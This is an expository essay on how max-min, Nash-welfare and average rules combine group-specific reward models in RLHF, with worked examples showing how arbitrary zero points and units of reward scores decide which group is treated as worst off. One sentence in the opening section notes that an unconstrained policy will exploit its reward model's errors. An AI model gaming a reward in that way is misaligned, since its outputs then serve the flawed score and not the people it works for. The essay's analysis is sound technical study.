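# What max-min and Nash-welfare preference learning equalizes between groups

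## How group preferences are learned and combined

Preference learning trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its responses are better. The usual method treats these people as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. Max-min and Nash-welfare preference learning are variants for populations with real disagreements. Developers sort the judges into groups, fit a separate scoring function to each group's choices, and then train one model for everybody to maximize either the lowest group score (max-min) or the product of the group scores (Nash welfare). Both rules come from welfare economics and social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In those fields, the rules are applied to numbers that represent how well off each person is. In language model training, a statistical procedure produces the numbers,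 and what they represent depends on the details of that procedure.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three steps. The first is training a language model to follow instructions, the second is collecting human comparisons and fitting a reward model to them, and the third is optimizing the language model against the reward model. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method others copied around the time of ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. RLHF is now one stage in a longer training process, and Lambert credits it mostly with the style of a model's answers and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

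The raw material is a choice. An annotator (a person, or sometimes a model simulating one) sees a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and marks the better one. The annotator does not record how much better it is. A reward model then attaches a number $r(x,y)$, the reward score, to every response. To get from choices to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

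$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ on prompt $x$. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give $y_1$ a 50% chance of being picked, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The score of $y_1$ minus the score of $y_2$ is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator picks $y_1$.

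Fitting means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices least surprising. If $y^+$ is the response an annotator chose and $y^-$ the one the annotator passed over, the quantity to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all recorded comparisons. This is the loss. A model that gives both responses the same score incurs a loss of 0.69 on that comparison. If the chosen response leads by one point the loss is 0.31, and if it trails by one point the loss is 1.31. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and the data leave open which outcome should count as zero.

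In the last step the language model becomes a policy, $\pi$: a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Training adjusts those probabilities to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The outer average is over prompts. The first term inside it is the average reward score of the policy's responses, and the second is a penalty for differing from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero only when the two policies coincide. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained policy closer to the reference policy, but some authors write the penalty with $1/\beta$, which reverses this effect.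 Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained to maximize its scores without constraint will eventually exploit its errors.

The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Inverting this formula gives the reward scores for which a given policy would be optimal, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels from every comparison. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this fact to train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, by substituting $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the reward score in the loss above. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds on DPO.

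### What pooling hides

These formulas don't include who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context and illustrate it with a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's choices together makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who needed the information lose a great deal.

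The arithmetic behind this is a weighted average. If group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the comparisons, the pooled data show

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_u \eta_u\, P_u(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

and a single reward model has only these averages to fit. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured the effect on a small scale, with GPT-4 playing annotators from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 70% of the minority's test choices correctly (the "minority" here being half the data). At two to one that fell to 49%, and at ten to one to 42%, worse than a coin flip. Accuracy for the majority stayed between 72% and 73% at every unequal ratio. These annotators were simulations with assigned preferences, so the figures show how the mechanism behaves and not how far real populations differ.

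Pooling can fail even when no group outnumbers another. The current version of *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses. Half of a population gives A, B and C reward scores of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. B is the obvious compromise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first half picks A over B 62% of the time and the second half does so 38% of the time, which averages to exactly 50%. The other two pairs also average to 50%. The best-fitting single reward model therefore gives all three responses the same score, as it would if everyone were indifferent between them.

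The behavior of a policy trained on that reward model is then close to accidental. If the scores are perfectly equal, the reward term is the same for every policy, so only the penalty matters and the optimum is the reference policy. With a finite sample, the scores will not be perfectly equal, and the winner may be A or C, which leaves half the population with a score of 0. A weak penalty lets even a small gap in scores shift a large amount of probability, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

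The exact tie depends on the symmetry of the numbers. If B's score rises to 0.6 for both halves, the pooled data favour B over A, and over C, by about 52 to 48. This fits a result that Siththaranjan and colleagues prove for preference learning with hidden context. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, pooled fitting ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another candidate. Halpern and colleagues observe that this voting rule tends to favour broadly acceptable responses. Pooling can therefore find the compromise, but it applies a voting rule that nobody chose and discards the information that any other rule would need.

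### Separate reward models and three ways to combine them

The remedy is to label each comparison with the group it came from. Developers then fit a separate reward model $r_m$ to the choices of each group $m$, using the same Bradley–Terry formula and loss. When the groups aren't known in advance, Chakraborty and colleagues infer them from the choices. Either way, a policy has a separate score for each group, $v_m$, which is its average reward score under group $m$'s reward model.

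Somebody still has to decide what to do with the list. The average rule, also called utilitarian, picks the policy with the highest mean of the $v_m$. The max-min rule, also called egalitarian, picks the policy whose lowest $v_m$ is highest. The product rule, also called Nash welfare, picks the policy with the highest product. (Nash learning from human feedback, in spite of its name, is something else: it looks for the equilibrium of a game between two policies.) Applied to the three-response example, the rules give this:

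| Policy | Score, first half | Score, second half | Average | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A or C, half the time each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Even with separate reward models, the average rule gives all the policies the same score. Max-min and the product both rank B above A and C. The last row complicates this comparison, because language models answer partly at random. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time has the same two average scores as one that always gives B, although half the population gets its worst response every time. Zhong and colleagues avoid this case in their analysis of reward scores by considering only policies that give one fixed response to each prompt.

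Another option is to combine the groups' scores for each response first, then average over responses. Under max-min, A and C then each score 0, as does any mixture of them, while B still scores ½. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this order in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Two methods can therefore both be described as egalitarian and still evaluate the mixed policy differently.

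The three rules belong to one family, the power means. For $M$ groups with positive scores,

$$W_\alpha(v_1,\dots,v_M) = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \le 1,\ \alpha \neq 0$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, $(v_1 v_2 \cdots v_M)^{1/M}$, and the policy that maximizes this mean also maximizes the product. As $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum, because the smallest score, raised to a large negative power, dominates the sum.

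Halpern and colleagues compare two responses. One is worth 2 to everybody, and the other is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The first scores 2 at every $\alpha$. The second scores 2 at $\alpha = 1$, 1.73 at $\alpha = 0$, 1.5 at $\alpha = -1$, and 1.07 at $\alpha = -10$, and its score approaches 1 as $\alpha$ goes to $-\infty$. Lowering $\alpha$ gives more weight to whoever has the lowest number. How this affects the gap between groups is a separate question, as is the effect of shifting or rescaling one group's numbers.

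Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) had already used the same family, with the exponent written as $1-\alpha$, in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They asked small groups of people in the UK for written opinions on political questions, had a language model draft 16 candidate consensus statements, predicted how far each participant would agree with each draft, and kept the draft with the highest combined prediction. For simplicity, they explicitly assume that preferences are cardinal (the size of a number is meaningful) and comparable (one person's number means the same as another's). In a separate experiment, they varied the combining rule and found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement rating.

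Chakraborty and colleagues go further and train the policy itself on the max-min rule. In each round, their algorithm finds the group with the lowest current average score and updates the policy to raise its score under that group's reward model, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They were inspired by the principle that society should maximize the minimum utility of its members, but their formula uses the output of a reward model in place of utility.

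### Four things a method might even out

That substitution is easy to miss because "utility", "preference" and "performance" can all refer to the same symbol, which could represent at least four different quantities.

Well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person. A low-income student who hears about the Pell Grant and can therefore pay for college gains well-being regardless of which response the annotators preferred.

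Agreement is how often or how closely a policy's output matches what a group's annotators choose, rate highly or answer in a survey. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a hypothetical model that perfectly matches a whole population's answers, which are split 50/50 between two options. In one group, 80% of members favour option A, but the model gives them that option 20% of the time. It makes the opposite mistake with the other group.

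A reward score is the number that a group's fitted model assigns to a response. In the example above, the model for each half of the population assigns B a score of ½.

Fit is how well a model predicts a group's recorded choices. A loss of 0.69 means the model predicts them about as well as a coin flip would. Ramesh and colleagues train their policy to minimize the highest group loss. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) calls its loss estimates, one for each simulated persona, "utilities" and applies a welfare function to them.

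A group can score high on one of these four quantities and low on another. For example, a reward model may predict perfectly that a group will reject nearly everything a policy produces, so the fit is excellent even though agreement is very low. When developers maximize the lowest group score, or the product of the scores, and call the result fair, which of the four quantities have they made more equal between the groups?

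## What a maximized minimum and a maximized product make equal

Suppose for now that the groups' scores are comparable, so that a point is worth the same to every group and a score of zero is equally bad for all of them. Even then, neither maximizing the lowest score nor maximizing the product of the scores requires the groups to have equal scores. Whether they do depends on which combinations of scores a policy can reach.

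Consider a single prompt with four possible responses, and two groups with these scores:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.95 |

The average rule picks A, the product rule picks B and the max-min rule picks D. The two groups rank the responses in opposite orders, so every switch from one response to another makes one group worse off.

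### The lowest score

Response D gives group 1 a score of 1.5 and group 2 a score of 1.3. No other response brings the two scores as close together, but the max-min rule doesn't penalize the remaining gap. Only C would raise group 2's score, and it would lower group 1's to 0.

A language model can also mix responses, giving D with probability $p$ and C otherwise. Group 1's average score is then $1.5p$, and group 2's is $1.3p + 1.5(1-p) = 1.5 - 0.2p$. Group 1's score rises with $p$ and group 2's falls, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal. This happens at $p = 15/17$, where both groups score $22.5/17$, or about 1.32.

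Here max-min does equalize, but compared with always answering D, group 1 loses about 0.18 points so that group 2 can gain about 0.02. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) report that the rule is commonly criticized for this, because it gives absolute priority to the slightest gain for the worst-off person, even if everyone else loses a great deal.

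The groups met because there was still a trade to make between them. The general condition uses the fact that a policy can mix, which makes the reachable lists of scores a convex set: every point on a straight line between two reachable lists is reachable too. The minimax theorem of game theory then guarantees that a max-min policy $\pi^*$ comes with weights $\lambda_m \ge 0$, adding up to one, for which

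$$\sum_m \lambda_m v_m(\pi) \le \sum_m \lambda_m v_m(\pi^*) \ \text{ for every policy } \pi, \qquad \lambda_m > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ v_m(\pi^*) = \min_k v_k(\pi^*)$$

The max-min policy also maximizes a weighted average, but all the weight falls on groups that are tied for last. In the example, the weights are 2/17 for group 1 and 15/17 for group 2. With these weights, C and D both average 1.32, B averages 1.24 and A averages 0.53, so no mixture can average more than 1.32. The groups with positive weight are equal because they are all at the minimum. Any other group can be any distance above it.

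The max-min rule can leave a gap between groups. Suppose group 1 gives C a score of 2 in the table instead of 0. C is still group 2's favourite response, and group 2 still can't get more than 1.5 from any policy. The rule now picks C every time, so group 1 gets 2 and group 2 gets 1.5. Mixing in any other response would only lower group 2's score. The rule puts all the weight on group 2. If a third group scored every response 10, the choice would stay the same and the gap between the highest and lowest scores would be 8.5 points.

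Max-min can also widen the gap between groups. Given one policy that scores (1, 1) and another that scores (1.1, 9), it picks the second. d'Aspremont and Gevers contrast it with more extreme egalitarian principles, which would approve of lowering someone's utility without benefiting anyone else because this shrinks the differences. Max-min never prefers such a change, but it can be indifferent to one. For example, if group 2 scores 1 under every policy, then (4, 1) and (1, 1) tie. The usual fix is leximin, a name that comes from the economist Amartya Sen. Leximin compares the worst-off first, then the second worst-off if those are tied, and so on. Here it picks (4, 1), the less equal of the two.

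Training usually adds the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The condition has the same form, since the same penalty applies whichever group is lowest, but the policy may now stop changing before the groups' rewards are equal. If the reference policy mostly answers A and the penalty is strong, group 2's reward stays lower and group 2 gets all the weight. Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm likewise ignores a better-off group's reward until that group becomes the lowest.

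### The product

B has the highest product, and it gives one group three times the score of the other. To see what the product rule balances, let $v^*$ be the list of scores at the policy with the highest product, all of them positive, and let $v$ be the scores of any other policy. Now follow the other policy with a small probability $t$ and the original one the rest of the time. Each group's score becomes $v^*_m + t(v_m - v^*_m)$. The product is highest exactly where the sum of the logarithms is highest, and as $t$ leaves zero that sum changes at the rate

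$$\sum_m \frac{v_m - v^*_m}{v^*_m}$$

If this were positive, a small enough step would raise the product, and $v^*$ would not be the best. So at the optimum

$$\sum_m \frac{v_m - v^*_m}{v^*_m} \le 0 \quad \text{for every reachable } v$$

Each term is one group's percentage gain or loss, so the inequality means that the percentage gains from any feasible change add up to no more than the percentage losses. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every $v$, the ratios $v_m/v^*_m$ average at most 1, so their geometric mean is also at most 1 and no policy has a higher product. Zhong and colleagues call such a solution proportionally fair, which is the standard name.

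The condition goes back to *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which considers two people who can gain by cooperating and rescales their utilities so that the point with the highest product becomes (1, 1). No reachable point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because the line from (1, 1) to that point would pass through points with a product above 1. In these units, changing either person's utility by 0.1 from (1, 1) is a 10% change.

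At B in the running example, the possible changes are:

| Change from B | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| To A | +50% | −100% | −50% |
| To C | −100% | +50% | −50% |
| To D | −50% | +30% | −20% |

The sum for a randomized policy is a weighted average of these sums, so it is also negative unless the policy always chooses B. B therefore beats every mixture, and the scores stay at 3 and 1. D fails the same test because group 1 gains 100% and group 2 loses only 23% in a move from D to B.

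The test requires that the policy can change in small steps. Suppose the only choices are (2, 2) and (5, 0.7), with no mixing. The product rule picks (2, 2), with a product of 4 against 3.5, although switching would raise the first group's score by 150% and lower the second's by only 65%. If mixing is allowed, the best policy uses the second option about 44% of the time, and the groups' scores are no longer equal.

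The difference between the rules is easier to see when the model can only answer A or C. If it answers A with probability $p$, the product of the groups' scores is $4.5p \times 1.5(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$ and would be for any positive numbers in place of 4.5 and 1.5. The product rule therefore gives each group's favourite an equal share of the responses, with scores of 2.25 and 0.75. Max-min sets $4.5p$ equal to $1.5(1-p)$, which gives $p = 1/4$, so the model answers C three times as often as A and both groups score 1.125.

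The percentage condition also implies that, with $M$ groups and no negative scores, the product rule gives each group at least $1/M$ of the highest score that any policy could give it. If a group had less, switching to its favourite policy would multiply its score by more than $M$, and that percentage gain would outweigh even a total loss for every other group. At B, both groups happen to get two-thirds of their best possible score. If group 1 gave A a score of 5, the rule would still pick B, but the shares would be 60% and 67%.

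A group's guaranteed share is worth nothing if no available option benefits it. *Welfarist Formulations for Diverse Similarity Search* (Barman, Das and colleagues, 2026) applies the product rule to search results, with attributes such as colours in place of groups. In one of its examples, only items with one particular attribute match the query, so the best list consists entirely of those items and every other attribute has a utility of zero. This is the right result for someone searching for a blue shirt, and Barman and colleagues count it as an advantage over fixed quotas. They add a small constant to each utility so that these zeros don't make the whole product zero, but this means a high product doesn't show that every group received something.

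Nash's worked example also ends unequally. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife in return. By the utilities Nash lists, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, but Nash describes these utility functions as arbitrary, so the numbers don't show that Bill did better. In a variant where the two can also pay each other, and money is a good enough measure of utility for both, the solution gives them the same profit. If one side can transfer points to the other at a constant one-for-one rate, the product is highest at an even split. That doesn't apply at B, because moving from B toward D takes five points from group 1 for each one that group 2 gains.

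The product rule can leave the worst-off group lower than the average rule does, although people often describe it as a compromise between the average rule and max-min. Barman and colleagues support that description by noting that the geometric mean of a list is never below its minimum or above its average. But that inequality compares three formulas applied to the same list, and the three rules generally choose different lists. In the running example, the product rule does fall between the other two, with a lowest score of 1, compared with 0 under the average rule and 1.3 under max-min. With three groups, it may not. Suppose one policy scores (1, 5, 5) and another scores (1.1, 1.2, 12). The average rule picks the second, while the product rule picks the first, because its product is 25 against about 16. If the model can mix the two policies, the product rule chooses the second about 35%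 of the time, which raises the lowest score only to about 1.04, still below the 1.1 under the average rule. The product rule gives up some of the worst-off group's gain because it also takes into account the middle group's fall from 5 to 1.2.

### What has to be comparable between groups

Everything above assumes that one group's points can be compared with another's, and the three rules rely on that assumption to different degrees. Social choice theorists measure this reliance by identifying which changes to the numbers don't affect a rule's choice, because the rule can't be using information that such a change destroys. The framework comes from Sen's 1970 work, in which a rule takes every individual's utility function and returns a ranking of the options.

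| Rule | Changes that never alter its ranking of fixed score lists | What it compares between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Adding a different constant to each group's scores; multiplying all scores by the same positive number | Gains and losses |
| Max-min | Applying the same increasing function to every group's scores | Levels |
| Product | Multiplying each group's scores by its own positive number | Only the position of zero |

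d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, prove that the average rule's invariance almost defines it. They impose three other conditions. The ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two (independence). An option that is better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher (the Pareto principle). And it makes no difference which person has which utility (anonymity). If a ranking satisfies these and also ignores each person's zero point, it has to rank options by the sum of utilities.

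The proof, adapted from the mathematician John Milnor, can be shown with two lists of utilities, (3, 1) and (2, 2). By anonymity, (3, 1) is exactly as good as (1, 3). Moving the zero points by subtracting 1 from the first person's utilities and 2 from the second person's turns the comparison between (1, 3) and (2, 2) into one between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Those are equally good by anonymity, so (3, 1) and (2, 2) are equally good too. The average rule's indifference to how scores are distributed therefore follows from treating every zero point as arbitrary.

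Max-min, by contrast, depends on who is lower but not on how much lower. If every score in the running example is replaced by its square root, for both groups, max-min still picks D from the four responses, while the average rule switches from A to B. In the same 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers use this invariance to characterize leximin. They keep independence, the Pareto principle and anonymity, require that people who are indifferent between all the options have no influence on the ranking, and rule out the reverse principle of always favouring the best-off. The average rule also satisfies these other conditions, and differs from leximin in which comparisons between people the ranking may use.

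This result needs a qualification for language models, because a policy's score is an average over random responses, and averages depend on the distances between numbers as well as their order. After the square roots, the max-min mixture answers D about 94% of the time instead of 88%. So a method that averages each group's reward scores and then maximizes the lowest average needs scores whose levels are comparable between groups and whose scale is meaningful within each group. The scores can be shifted or rescaled only if the same change is applied to every group.

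The product rule doesn't need a common unit. If all of group 1's scores triple, every product triples and the order stays the same. Nash relies on this, because each bargainer's utility is set to zero at the outcome in which they don't cooperate, but its scale is arbitrary. The 2002 survey by d'Aspremont and Gevers contains the matching theorem for positive scores. A ranking must order options by the product if it is continuous, satisfies the Pareto principle and anonymity, and never changes when any one person's scores are multiplied by a positive number. They prove this by taking logarithms, which turn separate multiplications into separate additions, and then applying the theorem about sums.

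Zhong and colleagues place the same facts within the family of power means, citing Hervé Moulin's textbook on fair division for six axioms that single out this family. One axiom requires that multiplying everyone's utility by the same number changes nothing. Another, the Pigou–Dalton principle, favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people. Within the family, only the product also gives the same ranking when each group's utility is rescaled separately, and only the average also gives the same ranking when each group's zero point is shifted separately. Park and colleagues also use six axioms from social choice theory to choose their rules for combining reward models.

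The product needs a fixed zero. The 1977 paper proves that it isn't enough for the groups to share a zero whose location is unknown. Suppose the choice must stay the same even if each group's scores are rescaled separately and the common zero moves. If we double group 1's scores, add 1 to everyone's, halve group 1's scores, and subtract 1 from everyone's, group 2's scores are unchanged but group 1's are half a point lower. Repeating such steps can shift and stretch each group's scores independently, so no comparison between groups is left. Under those conditions, the only rankings that satisfy independence and the Pareto principle are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail. This is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. The annotators' choices don't determine the zero, so something else has to fix it.

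Comparable levels and comparable units together don't make up for a missing zero, so the product is still excluded. For three or more people, the 2002 survey reports that very few rankings that use only this information also satisfy the Pareto principle, a weak symmetry condition and the requirement that indifferent people have no influence. Those that do are leximin, its mirror image that favours the best-off, and rankings that follow a weighted sum wherever the sums differ. The other intermediate power means are therefore excluded too. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, draws a similar conclusion about the whole programme, that even with comparable levels and differences, the usable rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

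The running example avoids these difficulties by assuming that scores have a common unit and a common, meaningful zero, so we can say that group 1 does three times as well as group 2 at B. Nebel (2024) calls this an interpersonal ratio scale and considers it the strongest kind of scale that is at all plausible for welfare. All three rules are meaningful on such a scale.

### Averaging before or after multiplying

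So far each group has had a single score, but a model answers many prompts. A developer can average each group's scores across prompts and then multiply the averages, or multiply the groups' scores within each prompt and then average the products. The order matters here, as it did for mixtures of responses, because it can reverse the choice under the product rule, though it makes no difference under the average rule.

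Suppose one policy gives 2 to group 1 and 0 to group 2 on one prompt, and the reverse on another. Each group averages 1, so the product of the averages is 1. The product on each prompt is 0, so the average of the products is 0. A second policy gives both groups 0.9 on both prompts, which comes to 0.81 either way. The first policy therefore scores higher than the second if we average before multiplying, but lower if we multiply first. The max-min ranking reverses in the same way, depending on whether we average before or after taking the minimum.

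For two groups, the gap between the calculations has a familiar form:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_1 r_2] = \mathbb{E}[r_1]\,\mathbb{E}[r_2] + \mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2)$$

The covariance is positive when the groups tend to do well on the same prompts and negative when one tends to do well where the other does badly. When the groups take turns, the covariance is −1.

Economists met this problem in the study of risk. d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss an example that goes back to Peter Diamond, in which two identical people face a fair coin toss. Under the first scheme, the first person gets a unit of utility whatever happens. Under the second, the coin decides which of them gets it. Under the third, the coin decides whether both get a unit or neither does. Each scheme hands out one unit on average, so the average rule ranks them equally. If the product rule averages over the coin before multiplying (the ex ante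 approach in economics), the values are 0, ¼ and ¼, so the second and third schemes are equally good. If it multiplies first (the ex post approach), the values are 0, 0 and ½, so tossing a coin to choose who gets the unit is no better than always favouring the same person.

Multiplying the two groups' values on each prompt before averaging across prompts can favor an erratic policy over a steady one that is equally fair. If both groups get 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, the average product is 2, compared with 1 if both groups get 1 on every prompt. The groups are equal on every prompt under both policies, so the higher average doesn't reflect greater fairness. Taking the square root of each prompt's product before averaging removes this advantage, and both policies then average 1.

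Published methods differ on whether they combine the groups' scores before or after averaging over prompts, and so do two versions of the same method. The earlier version of Zhong and colleagues' paper, titled *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, multiplies the groups' scores within each prompt, without taking a root, and averages the results. The current version averages each group's score over the prompts and then takes the geometric mean. Both versions call the objective Nash welfare.

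The better order for a deployed model depends on who sends the prompts. If every member of a group asks the whole range of questions, a good answer on one topic partly makes up for a bad answer on another. If some members ask only about the topic on which their group gets 0, they always get 0, even though the group's average is 1.

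## How the zero point and unit of reward scores decide who is worst off

The running example assumes that the two groups' scores share a zero point and a unit. Reward models that developers fit to comparisons come without that assurance. Since only differences between scores affect the fit, a constant added to a group's scores makes no difference to it. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the constant can even vary by prompt as well as by group:

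$$r'_m(x,y) = r_m(x,y) + c_m(x)$$

No amount of extra data would favour either $r_m$ or $r'_m$ over the other. Replacing $r_m$ with $r'_m$ changes the group's score for a policy, averaged over prompts, from $v_m$ to $v_m + \mathbb{E}[c_m(x)]$. Unless developers deliberately set this constant, it comes from accidents such as a reward model's random initialization.

The table below repeats the running example with two changes to group 2's scores. Each cell gives group 1's score, then group 2's.

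| | Original | Group 2 plus 4 | Group 2 times 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4.5, 0 | 4.5, 4 | 4.5, 0 |
| Response B | 3, 1 | 3, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Response C | 0, 1.5 | 0, 5.5 | 0, 4.5 |
| Response D | 1.5, 1.3 | 1.5, 5.3 | 1.5, 3.9 |
| Average rule picks | A | A | B |
| Max-min rule picks | D | A | B |
| Product rule picks | B | A | B |

Adding 4 to group 2's scores moves the max-min rule from D, group 2's second choice, to A, its last choice, even though group 2's preferences haven't changed. Group 1 now has the lower score at B and D, where group 2 used to, so the rule protects group 1 instead. If the policy can mix answers, it gives A 80% of the time and B otherwise, and both groups average 4.2. The product rule also moves to A.

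Whoever sets the constant $k$ added to group 2's scores decides which group the max-min rule favours, and can make the rule pick any of the four responses. It picks C when $k$ is below −1.3, D between −1.3 and 0.5, B between 0.5 and 3, and A above 3. When $k$ is low enough, group 2 always has the lowest score and gets its favourite, C. When $k$ is high enough, group 1 always has the lowest score and gets its favourite, A.

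Adding a constant to a group's reward scores does not change the average rule's choice. Of the three rules, the average rule is therefore the only one whose choice the fitted comparisons determine, and only if we accept the unit that the fitting produces.

If a method averages each group's scores over prompts before combining the groups, its comparison of the groups depends on one unknown number per group. If it instead combines the groups' scores on each prompt, there is an unknown number for every group on every prompt, so group 1 could count as worst off on cooking questions and group 2 on tax questions solely because of these unknown numbers.

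A theorist can remove the ambiguity by restricting which functions count as reward models. For example, Park and colleagues write each person's reward as the inner product of a shared list of features and a personal list of weights. If no weighted sum of the features is a nonzero constant across responses, adding a constant to a reward function takes it outside this class, so the zero point is unique. But that zero point is where the weighted features cancel, so it depends on the design of the features and is weak evidence about the annotators.

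Guaranteed minimums also depend on the zero point and unit of the scores. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) requires a protected group's welfare to stay above a threshold, using rewards fitted to comparisons. Suppose group 2 is the protected group, the threshold is 1, and the policy should otherwise do as well as possible for group 1. With the original scores, the policy answers B. Adding 4 to group 2's scores puts A well above the threshold, so the guarantee no longer protects group 2. If group 2's scores are tripled instead, the policy can meet the threshold by answering B a third of the time and A the rest.

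### Where the unit comes from

Tripling a group's scores, unlike shifting them, changes the predicted choices, so the data determine a unit. That unit measures how predictable the group is. A group that picks one response over another 90% of the time gets a score gap of $\log(0.9/0.1)$, about 2.20, while a group that picks it 60% of the time gets a gap of about 0.41. The first group may care five times as much, but the same gaps would appear if both groups cared equally and the second answered less reliably.

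A standard derivation of the Bradley–Terry model makes this precise. Suppose each response has a true value $u_m$ to the members of group $m$, an annotator perceives each value with a random error, and the annotator picks whichever response looks better. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-shaped curve, the Gumbel distribution, with scale $s_m$, then

$$P_m(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u_m(x,y_1) - u_m(x,y_2)}{s_m}\right)$$

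This is the Bradley–Terry model with $r_m = u_m/s_m$. Fitting it recovers only the ratio, so doubling what is at stake for a group ($u_m$) has the same effect on its scores as halving the size of its errors ($s_m$).

Suppose the last column of the table shows the responses' real values to the two groups on a common scale, and group 2's annotators make errors three times as large as group 1's. The fitted scores are then those in the first column. Max-min picks D from these scores but would pick B from the real values. The annotators' larger errors make group 2 look worse off than it is, so it gets a response it likes better. The direction of this effect depends on the zero point, because dividing a score by three brings it closer to zero. A noisy group therefore looks worse off than it is when its scores are positive and better off when they are negative.

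Errors can come from hurry, unclear instructions or hard comparisons. Disagreement within a group also shrinks its score gaps. Suppose 80% of a group's members pick $y_1$ over $y_2$ 95% of the time, while the other 20% pick it 5% of the time. Each member has a strong preference, with a score gap of 2.94 in one direction or the other. Together they pick $y_1$ 77% of the time, so the group's reward model gets a gap of 1.21. A group whose members all lean towards $y_1$ but hesitate could also pick it 77% of the time.

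*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as information rather than error. It learns a distribution of reward functions without using annotator identities or predefined groups. For each pair of responses, the share of functions that score a response higher is meant to match the share of annotators who chose it. This preserves strong opposing preferences that one reward model per group would average away. It doesn't help with the hesitant group, whose 77% would look like a division of opinion. To distinguish hesitation from disagreement, developers would need to know who made which choice, and ideally to show the same annotators the same pair more than once.

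If a group splits evenly on every pair, its reward model gives every response the same score, so no policy can raise or lower the group's average. This flat score is a constant term under the average rule and a constant factor under the product rule, so the group doesn't affect which policy either rule picks. Under max-min, it can. Suppose a third group with a flat score joins the running example. If its score is 5, max-min still picks D. If its score is 1, B and D tie, because the third group is at the bottom or tied for it in both. If its score is 0, all four responses tie. With the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, such a tie keeps the policy as close to the reference as possible. A group whose own score can't be improved can therefore stop the policy from improving for anyone else, and whether it does depends on an arbitrary constant.

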